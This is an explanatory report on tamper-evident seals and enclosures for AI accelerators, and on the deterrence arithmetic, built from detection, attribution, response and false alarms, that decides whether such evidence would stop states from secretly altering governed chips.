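# Tamper evidence and attribution as a deterrent to state attacks on AI chips

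## What tamper evidence is and which state attacks it can expose

Tamper evidence is the property of a device, seal or container that makes interference leave a mark an inspector can find later. Cryptographers and nuclear inspectors have relied on it for decades. More recently, researchers have proposed it for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence, as part of a broader idea that governments could check an AI agreement or enforce an export rule through mechanisms on the chips themselves. But the state under the rule often holds the chips, and with a good laboratory and enough time, it can probably defeat any physical protection on hardware in its own buildings. Tamper evidence would not stop such an attack, but the hope is that other governments would find out and that the state, expecting this, would leave the chips alone.

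### The chips and the mechanisms on them

The AI chips discussed here are accelerators, processors specialised for the arithmetic of large models. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 Nvidia H100s, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Firmware is the code that runs on a device beneath the ordinary software and handles its basic functions. Many devices accept only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. This makes firmware harder to replace than software, though physical attacks can bypass the check on devices without extra protection (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*).

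A governed chip is an accelerator with a mechanism to report on, or limit, what its holder does with it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study for the British research agency ARIA, sets out one detailed proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A small "guarantee processor" sits between the accelerator and the outside world and has access to the data and instructions that pass in and out. It can use a private key inside the device to sign a statement, for instance that a model took less than a given amount of computation to train, and a foreign government can check the signature without seeing the model. (A device's signed report about its identity and the firmware it is running is called attestation.) The processor could also enforce rules, such as stopping the accelerator if the holder has no current licence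 or has gone three months without installing a required update.

All of this fails if the holder can get at the processor, because anyone who reads out the key can sign any statement they like. The design therefore includes an enclosure, a protective boundary around a chip, board, tray or rack that shows or senses intrusion. Below, a "break" means any physical or firmware change that defeats the governing mechanism on a chip.

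### Resisting, responding and recording

A tamper-resistant design makes interference difficult, slow or expensive. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks through an accelerator, each of which controls an essential piece of logic and halts it unless a valid licence arrives. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the adjacent circuitry. The design relies on the amount of work this requires, not on anyone discovering the attempt.

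A tamper-responsive design detects interference and reacts without an inspector having to visit. The full version of the flexHEG enclosure would wipe the signing key when something disturbs it, and could also blow microscopic fuses so that the accelerator never runs again. A false alarm would do the same damage, and false alarms do happen with devices of this kind. Ross Anderson, the Cambridge security engineer, notes in *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, that aircraft holds can fall to −40°C, cold enough to set off modules that treat freezing as an attack. His group bought cryptographic modules on eBay and found that they no longer worked when they arrived.

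A tamper-evident design only leaves a mark. The chip keeps working, so a cheating holder can go on using it, but a false alarm (a mark on a chip nobody tampered with) doesn't disable it either. Petrie and Aarne expect tamper-evident enclosures to be simpler and quicker to build than tamper-responsive ones, since they probably need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism. The drawback is that someone has to inspect the enclosures in person.

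Tamper evidence and tamper response overlap in practice. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit or material whose random manufacturing variations yield a key that is hard to copy. If engineers build one into the wall of an enclosure, an intruder who damages the wall also destroys the key, and the chip can no longer sign its reports. The missing signatures are evidence of tampering. If the key also unlocks other functions, destroying it disables them, which makes it a tamper response too.

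### From naval keys to accelerators

The idea has a long history in the protection of secret keys. Navies weighted their codebooks so that they would sink when the crew threw them overboard, and some mechanical cipher machines erased their settings when anyone opened the case. Anderson connects the later concern with keys in transit to the Walker family, who sold US Navy key material to the Russians for about two decades. Engineers then set out "to reduce the street value of key material to zero", either with a device from which the key was hard to extract or with one that made any theft of the key obvious. Couriers carried paper keys in "tattle-tale containers" so that theft would be obvious.

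Evidence worked there because discovery was nearly the whole remedy. Once a navy knows a key has leaked, it stops using it, and the stolen key becomes worthless. Governed chips are a less favourable case. The navy was guarding its own property, whereas the party with the motive to tamper with a chip is usually its custodian, meaning the organisation or state on record as holding the chip and answerable for it. Discovering tampering in June also does not undo the training of a model that was finished in March. Discovery matters for chips because other governments can respond to it, so the approach depends on whether the expected response outweighs the gain from cheating.

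*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, applied tamper evidence to AI hardware. It distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A covert attacker tampers only if it expects nobody to find out, while an open attacker doesn't try to hide the tampering. A mark on a chip can therefore influence only the covert attacker. Which kind of attacker a state is has little to do with its skill or money, and can change from one year to the next.

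CNAS recommended introducing protections in stages. Firmware updates could come first, with an early version of an operating licence on exported chips. Making devices tamper-evident was a "promising and relatively feasible next step", and would be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. Later generations of chips would move towards full tamper-proofing, which would make inspections less important. CNAS thought that leading firms could develop the necessary hardware security in 18 months to four years of serious work.

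### Why evidence might be enough against a state

When Petrie and Aarne were writing, only four devices on sale held the top rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. The devices came from IBM and a firm called Private Machines, and nobody had publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne still think states can likely compromise the best current enclosures, but they find the cost per device hard to estimate.

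An older IBM module, the 4758, gives some idea of the limits of physical barriers. Anderson and his students worked on it from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way through the hardware. But they found flaws in the interface of the banking software that most customers ran on it, which let a programmer with ordinary access make the module leak keys. A seal would not have recorded such an attack, so any evidence of it has to come from the software and firmware.

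An enclosure that can be defeated may still be good enough for verification, which here means checking what chips have done. Petrie and Aarne say it is sufficient that tampering with a large number of devices could not go undetected. A state that remains in an agreement and wants others to think it complies is almost by definition a covert attacker, because there would be nothing to verify if it were prepared to cheat openly. To gain much, it would have to alter many chips, and each one adds to the chance that a random inspection finds tampering and makes more work for staff who might talk. The enclosure therefore only has to be good enough that the state cannot count on getting thousands of altered chips past the inspectors, even if its best laboratory could defeat the enclosure on a single chip. Petrie and Aarne give the example of Cold War seals, some of which can apparently be defeated,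 though doing that unnoticed to a large fraction of the accelerators in a data centre would probably still be difficult.

Large numbers help the inspectors if the attack sometimes fails or leaves a trace. They help much less if a laboratory finds a reliable way through one enclosure that leaves no trace, because the same method will work on every enclosure of that design. Petrie and Aarne suggest layering different kinds of protection, which at least prevents one discovery from defeating all of them. Only hostile testing can show whether a given design has such a weakness.

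Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reaches a similar standard by distinguishing between types of attacker. Against commercial firms and well-resourced non-state groups, protection has to make circumvention cost more than compliance. States, however, have laboratories that can edit and probe individual circuits, so Ansari argues that the right goal against them is "tamper-evident assurance", on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), rather than absolute tamper-proofing. The agency cannot switch off a signatory's nuclear plants, but it keeps accounts of declared material, inspects sites and monitors them remotely, so that a diversion leaves evidence. Ansari admits that the comparison makes chips look slightly easier to track than they are, because nuclear material, unlike chips, gives off radiation that detectors at a border can pick up.

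The two works differ on how far a state could scale up a physical attack. Ansari calls it economically implausible to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one, but gives no cost estimate. Petrie and Aarne can imagine a state systematically disabling the mechanism on chip after chip, at least once it no longer has to hide, with the feasibility depending on the success rate, the equipment and the time each chip takes. Accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so a process that cost a few thousand per chip would look cheap to a state with no other way to get unrestricted ones. Without a measured cost, it seems unwise to assume that expense will prevent these attacks and that tamper evidence is only a backup.

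Neither work claims certainty. Petrie and Aarne want violations to be risky and costly enough to deter most potential violators, and they cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a treaty that achieved this without perfect verification. The convention is an odd precedent because it has no standing inspection regime, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it.

### What later discovery is worth, attack by attack

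Tamper evidence is most useful when a state secretly alters many of the chips it holds. Petrie and Aarne expect a covert state operation to involve perhaps hundreds of specialists, and every altered chip must pass inspection for as long as inspections continue. To avoid being caught, the state could report altered chips as lost or unavailable, which is plausible for a handful but suspicious for thousands, provided that somebody keeps a register of who holds the chips and how many. It could look for a firmware flaw that it might be able to exploit on every chip of the same model without disturbing the enclosure. It could also finish before the next inspection, since a training run as long as DeepSeek's would fit between two quarterly inspections, and the state would then have the model whatever happened to the chips. Late discovery cannot undo that, but knowing beforehand that discovery is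 likely can deter the state.

Tamper evidence cannot deter a state that expels the inspectors and announces that it will use the chips as it pleases. The seals may record every break, but the state has already exposed itself, and a broken seal does not stop the chip from working. Petrie and Aarne therefore say that when a mechanism has to guarantee future behaviour, the enclosure must disable the accelerator before the attacker gets round the rules. That is a much harder engineering problem. A state attacking openly might assign thousands of experts to defeating the enclosure, and can ruin as many chips as it likes while learning. Petrie's main threat model for the off-switch is a clandestine non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion, while a state openly unlocking chips is the "ambitious" threat model.

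In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe a cruder fallback for treaties, in which every chip sits in a monitored facility, the power goes off wherever verification gives no assurance, and the whole site shuts down as a last resort. They regard shutdown as reliable even in the worst case, but they analyse only technical feasibility and set sovereignty aside. Sovereignty is most of the problem in an open seizure, because a state that controls the site can switch the power back on.

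Tamper evidence still helps indirectly against states that attack openly. By exposing covert tampering, it forces a state that wants unrestricted chips to break the agreement openly and lose whatever it gained from seeming to comply. It may also give some warning, because a state that plans to seize a whole fleet would want to practise on a few chips first, and tamper evidence could expose that covert practice.

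Sampling inspections are less useful against the theft of a secret from a single device, such as a signing key or a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). One compromised chip may be enough, and inspectors who sample a small share of a large fleet will probably miss it. If they do find it, the discovery is more useful when the secret can be replaced. As with the navy's keys, a stolen signing key can be retired. Other governments stop accepting signatures from that chip, which ends the damage if every chip has its own key. Discovery can't undo the theft of weights. Petrie and Aarne also consider chips that need a piece of secret firmware to run, where a single leaked copy, perhaps from one disloyal employee of the manufacturer, could unlock every device. To protect data and keys from theft, they want the enclosure to erase them on intrusion. They also suggest that each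 accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that a missing signal prompts an investigation well before the next scheduled visit.

A third state may interfere with chips it does not hold, either to steal the weights or to make the chips fail. Petrie and Aarne compare the danger of sabotage with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and describe accelerators that slow a rival's programme by producing unpredictable errors. Here the custodian is the victim and wants the evidence. It can examine its own chips as often as it likes and take suspect ones out of service, so even a late discovery limits the harm. But a damaged enclosure looks much the same whoever damaged it, so finding a break is not enough to make it an attributable break, meaning one that can be traced to a responsible state with enough confidence to act on. A third state could even tamper with chips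 to throw suspicion on the custodian.

Tamper evidence cannot expose a flaw inserted during design or manufacture, because the chip is compromised before it is enclosed and later inspections will correctly find the enclosure untouched. Petrie and Aarne see a particular risk where the states under verification help design and make the hardware, since one of them could steer the design towards a weakness it knows how to exploit. Excluding these states would not be an easy solution, because their participation is also part of what would make the hardware acceptable to all of them. Ansari rates supply-chain compromise as a more serious state threat than laboratory attacks on individual chips, because a single backdoor affects an entire production run.

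Existing security hardware does not solve the problem. Many processors have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area meant to protect code and data even from the machine's owner, but *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) observes that current versions assume an honest manufacturer and are not secure against physical attack. The remedies have to start at the factory. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a statistical sample of finished chips. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design of the guarantee processor so that outsiders can compare it with scans of randomly chosen specimens, or installing processors from several manufacturers and having them check one another's results. Sampling suits a flaw present throughout a production run, since every specimen contains it, but the examiners still have to recognise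 it.

### How much of this exists

Very little work on tamper evidence for AI chips has reached hardware. Ansari's April 2026 survey found that nobody had fabricated the flexHEG metering architecture or Petrie's off-switch, or tested either against physical attack. A flexHEG prototype takes high-resolution measurements of power use, but it demonstrates the monitoring and not the enclosure. Ansari worked from published material and acknowledges that classified or proprietary projects may be further along. Nvidia's H100 already has signed firmware and attestation, but Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim these features would withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

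Forecasts for tamper evidence are more optimistic than the results so far. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne proposed developing a "best-effort" tamper-evident enclosure that could be added to existing data-centre hardware within one to three years, with two to ten person-years of work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tamper-evident chips, in which it includes cameras, seals and possibly remote attestation, as highly feasible within one to five years, but says they also need enforcement. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists robust protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, as an open challenge. These assessments are compatible, since recording an intrusion is easier than preventing one. The timelines are estimates, however, and the shortest from CNAS, 18 months from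 January 2024, ended in mid-2025.

Even a finished design would take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a mechanism built into the accelerator would need 3.7 to 7.9 years, from the day a manufacturer starts work, to displace older chips in frontier development. Treaty drafters seem to favour inspectors and cameras for this reason. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared in July 2026, seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras, and four include on-chip verification mechanisms. Seals and cameras can be added to hardware that is already running, and data centres typically have the cameras.

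## Calculating whether discovery would deter a state

Seals and inspectors deter tampering only if a state expects discovery to harm it more than the tampering would benefit it. Discovery harms the state only if inspectors find the altered chips, other governments conclude that the state was responsible, and those governments then respond. Any of these steps can fail, so the calculation multiplies together the chances that each one succeeds.

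### The condition and a worked example

Let D be the chance that inspectors find the tampering. Let A be the chance that governments attribute it to the right state once inspectors have found it, and R the chance that they respond once they have attributed it. If the response inflicts a loss L, and the state gains G from the altered chips, tampering does not pay when

D × A × R × L > G

G appears without a probability because the state may keep its gain, such as a finished model, even after discovery.

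Suppose a state holds 100,000 governed chips and considers altering 1,000 of them. For illustration, let D be 0.95, A be 0.6 and R be 0.5. Inspectors could reach that value of D with a random sample of about 300 chips if every altered chip carried a mark and they never missed a mark. The product of the three values is 0.285, so the loss has to exceed about 3.5 times the gain to deter the state. The state would escape punishment about seven times in ten, even though the inspectors are nearly certain to find the tampering.

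The state also chooses how many chips to alter. If it altered 100, inspecting the same sample would catch it only about 26% of the time, and the loss needed to deter it would rise to about 13 times its gain. But that gain would probably be a tenth of the gain from altering 1,000 chips, so a loss of 1.3 times the larger gain would be enough. If the state altered 10,000 chips, it would face almost the same chance of punishment as if it altered 1,000, for perhaps ten times the gain. A fixed penalty therefore works worst against the largest schemes, and governments would have to increase the penalty with the number of altered chips.

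### Punishing a state that complied

The condition so far assumes that a state which leaves its chips alone is safe. But inspectors may mistake a fault or a clumsy repair for tampering, and other governments may then punish an innocent state. Call the chance of this W. If the state tampers, it gains G and loses L with a probability of 0.285 (taking this as its total chance of punishment, whatever the evidence). If it complies, it gains nothing and still loses L with probability W. Compliance is the better choice when

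(D × A × R − W) × L > G

With W at 0.05, the bracket shrinks to 0.235 and the multiple rises from 3.5 to about 4.3. The threat works only if complying lowers the state's chance of punishment. If W reached 0.285, the state would run the same risk whether or not it attacked, and no penalty would deter it. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) derives the same rule for cyberattacks: an attacker strikes only if its benefit exceeds the increase in its chance of facing retaliation.

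The table varies one number at a time, starting from D = 0.95, A = 0.6 and R = 0.5.

| Case | Chance of punishment if the state tampers | Chance of punishment if it complies | Loss needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrongful punishment | 0.285 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Some wrongful punishment | 0.285 | 0.05 | 4.3 |
| Certain detection | 0.300 | 0.05 | 4.0 |
| Attribution at 0.8 | 0.380 | 0.05 | 3.0 |
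| Response at 0.8 | 0.456 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| More wrongful punishment | 0.285 | 0.15 | 7.4 |
| As much punishment for complying as for tampering | 0.285 | 0.285 | No loss is enough |

Perfect detection hardly helps because detection was already good, while attribution and response have more room to improve. The figure for a readier response slightly overstates the benefit, since governments that respond more readily to real tampering will probably also respond more readily to mistakes. If W rose in the same proportion, the multiple would be 2.7.

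A false alarm leads to wrongful punishment only if governments attribute the supposed tampering to the accused state and decide to respond. If they treated false alarms like real findings, a W of 0.05 would correspond to a false alarm in one inspection round out of six. If they could clear up most mistakes with only modest harm to the accused state, say a tenth of the full penalty, the multiple would fall back to 3.6. Giving innocent states a quick way to clear their names therefore makes cheating less attractive, even though it looks like a concession.

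*Inspector Leadership*, a chapter of Avenhaus and Canty's book *Compliance Quantified* (1996), describes avoiding false alarms as "clearly in both players' interest". Petrie and Aarne also want false positives to be rare, because they would disrupt the data centre.

### What the gain is worth to the state

G should measure what the compute is worth to the state, which may be far more than the chips' market price. At $30,000 each, 1,000 chips cost $30 million. If G equals that price, the loss needed to deter the state, with wrongful punishment included, is more than about $128 million. If the state values the compute at ten times its market price, perhaps because it cannot buy unrestricted chips anywhere or believes it is in a race, G rises to $300 million and the necessary loss to about $1.28 billion, or 43 times the chips' market price. A response that costs the state $200 million would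 be more than enough in the first case but far too small in the second.

The market price can also overstate the gain from tampering. The state already has the chips, so it gains only the difference in value between restricted and unrestricted use, which may be small if the rules permit most of what it wants to do. It also has to pay for the attack. A few thousand dollars per chip adds up to a few million, which matters if the gain is $30 million but hardly matters if it is $300 million.

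L also depends on the state's own valuation. A government that regards advanced AI as a matter of survival may accept trade losses that would deter a less committed one.

### When the inspectors also have a choice

Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game. An inspector with limited resources checks whether another party follows rules that it has some reason to break. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s, and it has since spread to auditing, insurance and pollution. A presentation by Krieger at an IAEA conference defines nuclear safeguards as effective when legal behaviour is the state's equilibrium strategy, meaning that the state cannot do better by switching to a violation.

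*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) gives a simple version for arms control. A state that complies gets 0, one that violates the agreement undetected gets d, and one that is caught loses b. If β is the chance that inspectors miss a violation, the state complies when b(1 − β) > dβ. If d equals b, inspectors have to catch more than half of all violations, and if d is ten times b, they have to catch more than ten in eleven. This is the same condition as before, except that b is the loss from being caught minus the gain from the violation. If the chance of getting caught and punished is 0.285, b therefore has to be about 2.5 times d, one less than the earlier multiple of 3.5.

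False alarms change more than the arithmetic. Avenhaus supposes that they occur with probability α and cost the state f and the inspector e. The state's condition becomes b(1 − β) > dβ + fα, a subtraction like the one for W. But the inspector now has a problem too. If the state were certain to comply, verification could produce nothing except false alarms, so the inspector would rather not verify. Without verification, however, the state would rather cheat. The result is an equilibrium in which the inspector verifies some of the time and the state cheats some of the time. The state's probability q of cheating is given by

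1/q = 1 + (c − a)(1 − β) / (eα)

where a is the inspector's loss from a violation it detects and c its larger loss from one it misses. Suppose that catching a violation saves the inspector ten times what a false alarm costs it, and that it misses 5% of violations. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the state cheats about 0.5% of the time. With a rate of 20%, it cheats about 2.1% of the time.

Neither the penalty b nor the state's gain d appears in this formula. In this equilibrium, a harsher penalty lets the inspector verify less often but does not reduce cheating. This result counts against relying on heavy sanctions to make up for weak inspections.

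Avenhaus's solution is for the inspector to commit itself in advance. The inspector always verifies and chooses only how sensitive to make the alarm, with fewer false alarms meaning more missed violations. If it announces this choice credibly, full compliance becomes an equilibrium. For chips, the equivalent would be an agreement that fixes the inspections and the standard of evidence beforehand, so that governments cannot skip the work later.

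Avenhaus also considers a violator that keeps whatever it gained before discovery. The gain grows steadily through the year, and a thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to find any violation. If that is the only inspection, the state complies only if the penalty exceeds a full year's gain. One interim inspection that never errs halves the necessary penalty, because a state that starts in January, or just after an inspection at midsummer, can profit for only six months. If the interim inspection misses half of all violations, the penalty must be two-thirds of a year's gain.

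Steady growth is a doubtful assumption for a training run, because a half-trained model may be worth little, while a finished one is worth its full value from the day training ends. If inspectors in the worked example always came before that day and took the altered chips out of service, the state would profit only in the one case in twenty where they missed the tampering. A loss of about a fifth of the hoped-for gain would then deter it, even with a W of 0.05. If they came the day after training ended, the loss needed to deter it would again be 4.3 times the hoped-for gain.

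### When better evidence weakens deterrence

An inspection game usually has one suspect, but the model by Baliga and colleagues has one defender and several possible attackers, at most one of whom gets an opportunity to strike. The defender sees a signal, which may be that nothing unusual has happened, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. It can get a false alarm, miss an attack, or blame the wrong attacker. Blaming the wrong attacker nearly had serious consequences in 1998, when three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into US military computers. The Defense Department attributed the intrusions to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi.

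The defender in the model gets a benefit y from punishing the guilty party and a net loss of 1 − y from punishing an innocent one. It therefore retaliates against a suspect only if its confidence in that suspect's guilt exceeds 1 − y. If y is 0.25, it must be more than 75% confident. Its confidence depends on the evidence and on who else might have carried out the attack. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects the others less, so they attack more. Russian military intelligence seems to have relied on a similar effect when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics from North Korean internet addresses.

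In this model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. So does detecting more attacks, if the defender can correctly identify who was behind the newly detected ones or if detection and identification are independent of each other. Deterrence can even improve when the defender stops noticing attacks that it cannot attribute confidently enough to retaliate, because those attacks make the evidence against everyone else less clear.

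But detecting more attacks can also do harm. A numerical example shows this, with Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as the possible attackers. Iran needs to be 75% confident of who attacked before it retaliates. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest look Israeli. A Saudi attack is equally likely to go unnoticed, look Israeli or look Saudi. In equilibrium, Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. An attack that looks Israeli is Israeli with probability 16/21, or about 76%, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate, and an attack that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi.

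Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now appear to come from Saudi Arabia. Iran is no longer confident enough that apparently Saudi attacks are really Saudi to retaliate, so Saudi Arabia attacks whenever it can. More of the apparently Israeli attacks are now Saudi, and Iran's confidence that such an attack is really Israeli falls to two-thirds. Iran therefore stops retaliating altogether, and both countries attack at every opportunity, even though Iran detects more attacks than before.

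### Chips with a recorded custodian

Tampering is easier to attribute for most chips, because a register names the custodian and altering 1,000 chips takes long physical access to a building that the custodian controls. There is much more doubt about whether anyone tampered than about who did. If inspectors find more tampering by checking more chips with the same method, detection and identification are roughly independent, because an extra broken seal in a larger sample is no harder to attribute than the ones they would have found anyway. The result that better detection helps deterrence should therefore carry over.

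A more sensitive sensor may also react to faint damage that a technician, a rough delivery or a foreign saboteur could have caused. Inspectors would then find more breaks but be less sure what caused each one.

The register is also less informative when several parties have access to the chips, for example when a company in one country operates them for customers in another. In a version of the model where one attacker can imitate others, Baliga and colleagues find that it prefers to imitate those who are more aggressive and whose attacks are easier to detect and identify. A custodian with a clear entry in the register and a reputation for cheating fits that description well, so a saboteur would most like to frame that custodian.

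Better detection can make an attack more likely even when there is only one suspect. In another example by Baliga and colleagues, the defender sees a suspicious signal after three-quarters of attacks and in a quarter of cases where nothing happened. The attacker strikes with a probability of 1/4. The defender then acquires a test that gives conclusive proof in a quarter of attacks, while half still produce only the ambiguous signal and the last quarter go unnoticed. The defender's information is strictly better, but the probability of attack rises to 1/3. An ambiguous signal without proof is now weaker evidence of an attack, so the defender retaliates after such a signal only a third of the time, down from two-thirds.

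Something similar could happen with chips. Suppose a laboratory develops a method that finds unmistakable tool marks on some altered chips. A broken seal without tool marks will then look more like an accident, and the custodian can exploit this if it knows about the method. A defender that improves its information without the attacker's knowledge can only benefit, so inspectors have a reason to keep some of their tests secret. But secret tests are hard to reconcile with an agreement in which every party has to trust the equipment.

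Baliga and colleagues show that all attackers strike less often if the defender can commit in advance to a retaliation policy. In one example, the best policy raises the chance of retaliation after strong evidence from a half to three-quarters and lowers it after weak evidence from a half to zero. Once the threat has deterred most attacks, most of the remaining weak signals are false alarms. Seal alarms would also become less reliable as tampering became rarer. If inspectors catch 95% of tampering and raise a false alarm 5% of the time, an alarm is right about 68% of the time when one state in ten tampers, but only 16% of the time when one in a hundred does. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and forbearance when it is not.

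Two of the model's other assumptions fit chips poorly. Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender wants to retaliate once it is sure who attacked. A government that depends on trade with the guilty state, or wants to save the agreement, may not want to, and the R of 0.5 in the worked example allows for this. They also treat the rate of false alarms as given, but a custodian runs the building and could raise that rate by letting its technicians damage enclosures regularly, until a broken seal is only weak evidence of an attack.

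### Which numbers have evidence behind them

In his foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's *Inspection Games over Time* (2020), the game theorist Akira Okada separates technical parameters, such as detection probabilities, from political ones. The technical parameters are enough to calculate the best inspection schedule if the inspector only wants to find a violation as early as possible. Calculating whether a state would be deterred also requires assumptions about what the state wants and fears.

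For chips, experiments can reduce uncertainty about D more than about the other terms. Sampling theory gives the chance that inspectors pick an altered chip, and hostile testing can show how often they would recognise it, at least for the attacks the testers think of. A trial without tampering would give a false-alarm rate. Much of this work remains to be done. Even for the simpler task of recognising a training run from its power consumption, Ansari found no published study of the false-positive rate.

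The worked example uses guesses for A and R. Cases like the one in Abu Dhabi show that misattribution happens, but a few well-known incidents are not enough to estimate how often, and cyberattacks have no register of custodians. W depends partly on the rate of false alarms, which can be measured, and partly on how governments would respond to them, which is a guess. Economists can estimate what a given sanction would cost. How much the state values the compute is the hardest to observe, and the state has good reason to misrepresent it.

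Even with accurate inputs, these models can make wrong predictions. Avenhaus applied one to ticket inspection on Munich's public transport, where the fare and the fine are known exactly. According to the model, the operator should check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, which is roughly what Munich did. The model also predicts that fines will cover the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suspects that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets. A state that hosts the same inspection teams for years would presumably learn to recognise them too.

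The guesses also matter more than the measurements. If D lies between 0.8 and 0.95, A between 0.3 and 0.9, and R between 0.2 and 0.8, their product ranges from 0.048 to 0.684. Without wrongful punishment, a loss of 1.5 times the gain is enough to deter the state at the top of this range, but the loss must be 21 times the gain at the bottom. With a W of 0.05, no loss is large enough at the bottom.

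It is probably more useful to work backwards from the size of the penalty to the chance of punishment needed to deter a state. If governments believe the worst loss they could credibly inflict is twice the state's gain from tampering, the chance of punishment must be at least 0.5 higher for a state that tampers than for one that complies. With D at 0.95 and W at 0.05, attribution and response would each have to succeed about 76% of the time.

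## Choosing seals and enclosures that record physical tampering

In the worked example, inspectors had a 95% chance of finding the tampering, assuming every altered chip carried a mark and they never missed one. How close they could come to 95% in practice depends on the seals and enclosures around the chips, and on how hard these would be for an intruder to repair or counterfeit.

### Where to draw the boundary

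An enclosure can surround a chip package, a circuit board, a tray of several accelerators, a rack or a whole room. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be faster to design and deploy because they don't have to fit so tightly around a particular accelerator. But an intruder who gets through a larger enclosure reaches more chips, and its larger surface has more places where flaws can occur.

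The table shows the trade-off for a fleet of 100,000 accelerators. It assumes four accelerators to a tray and 72 to a rack, as in Nvidia's NVL72, and 10,000 to a room. For illustration, it assumes each accelerator has a 5% chance of needing repair in a given year.

| Boundary | Enclosures to inspect | Accelerators exposed by one breach | Chance that an accelerator inside needs repair within a year |
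|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package or single board | 100,000 | 1 | 5% |
| Tray | 25,000 | 4 | 19% |
| Rack | about 1,390 | 72 | 98% |
| Room | 10 | 10,000 | practically certain |

The need for repairs is the main argument against sealing whole racks. Ideally an enclosure would stay shut for the life of the hardware, but almost every rack would contain a faulty accelerator within a year. Petrie and Aarne suggest building in spares. If 5% of accelerators fail each year, a rack would have to tolerate seven failures to have a 97% chance of staying shut for a year, so up to a tenth of its capacity could end up idle. That is more than the extra cost they guess developers would accept in ordinary circumstances (1–2%) or to satisfy a regulation (5%), though less than the 20% they guess developers would accept with high-level backing. Spares suit the NVL72 better than Google's grids of TPUs, because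 the NVL72's accelerators connect through a hub, while one dead device in a grid disrupts the routing of data.

At the other extreme, the enclosure can be part of the chip package. The manufacturer can then add it before the chip passes through other hands, and an intruder needs specialised equipment such as a focused ion beam workstation, which can alter individual circuits. According to Anderson's *Tamper Resistance*, anyone can rent such a machine for about $100 an hour, but few people have the skill to reverse-engineer the chip. Governments would have to wait for new chips with this kind of enclosure, because only the chip's maker can add it and existing chips can't be retrofitted.

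Circuit boards are much easier to attack than chips. The features an intruder has to alter are between a hundred and a million times larger, according to *SoK*, a 2025 review of attacks on circuit boards by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor for the USENIX security conference. The review recommends encrypting and authenticating whatever passes between chips, so that an intruder gains nothing from the wiring and has to attack a chip instead. Designers could then leave most of the wiring outside the strongest enclosure. However, power regulators, reset lines and other simple circuits still need physical protection because they cannot run cryptography.

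A room is the easiest boundary to set up, but the custodian's technicians enter it every day, so an opened door is not evidence of tampering.

For accelerators already in service, the tray is probably the best compromise. A breach exposes four chips, and if a chip fails, the operator can replace the tray without opening it. Petrie and Aarne also see a case for putting a larger enclosure around a chip-sized one, since the outer enclosure makes it harder to get tools near the inner one.

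### What an intruder would have to restore

The simplest mark is a random pattern, such as glitter in a drop of lacquer over a screw. Inspectors photograph the seal at installation, keep the picture out of the custodian's reach, and compare it with a new photograph on a later visit. A forger has to reproduce the pattern in as much detail as the inspectors check, or remove the original and put it back undamaged. These seals are cheap and need no power.

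A conventional seal has to preserve the sign of tampering until someone inspects it, which gives an intruder time to hide or erase the sign or fit a fresh counterfeit. Roger Johnston, who led seal research at Los Alamos National Laboratory, considers this a fundamental weakness (*New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, 2006). He proposes an "anti-evidence" seal instead. At installation, the inspector stores information in the seal showing that nobody has tampered with it, and the seal erases this information as soon as it detects an intrusion. To hide the intrusion, the intruder would have to recreate the erased information. An inspector also cannot claim to have checked the seal without doing so, because checking it requires reading the stored information. By 2006, Johnston's team had built nearly two dozen prototypes, some purely mechanical.

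Conductive meshes apply the same principle to a cryptographic key. The manufacturer wraps the device in fine conductors, closes it and loads a key. A sensing circuit wipes the key if a conductor breaks, and a battery keeps the circuit running when the power is off. An inspector checks for tampering by asking the device to sign a random number, which it cannot do if the key has been wiped. A forger would have to get in without disturbing the conductors or obtain the key some other way.

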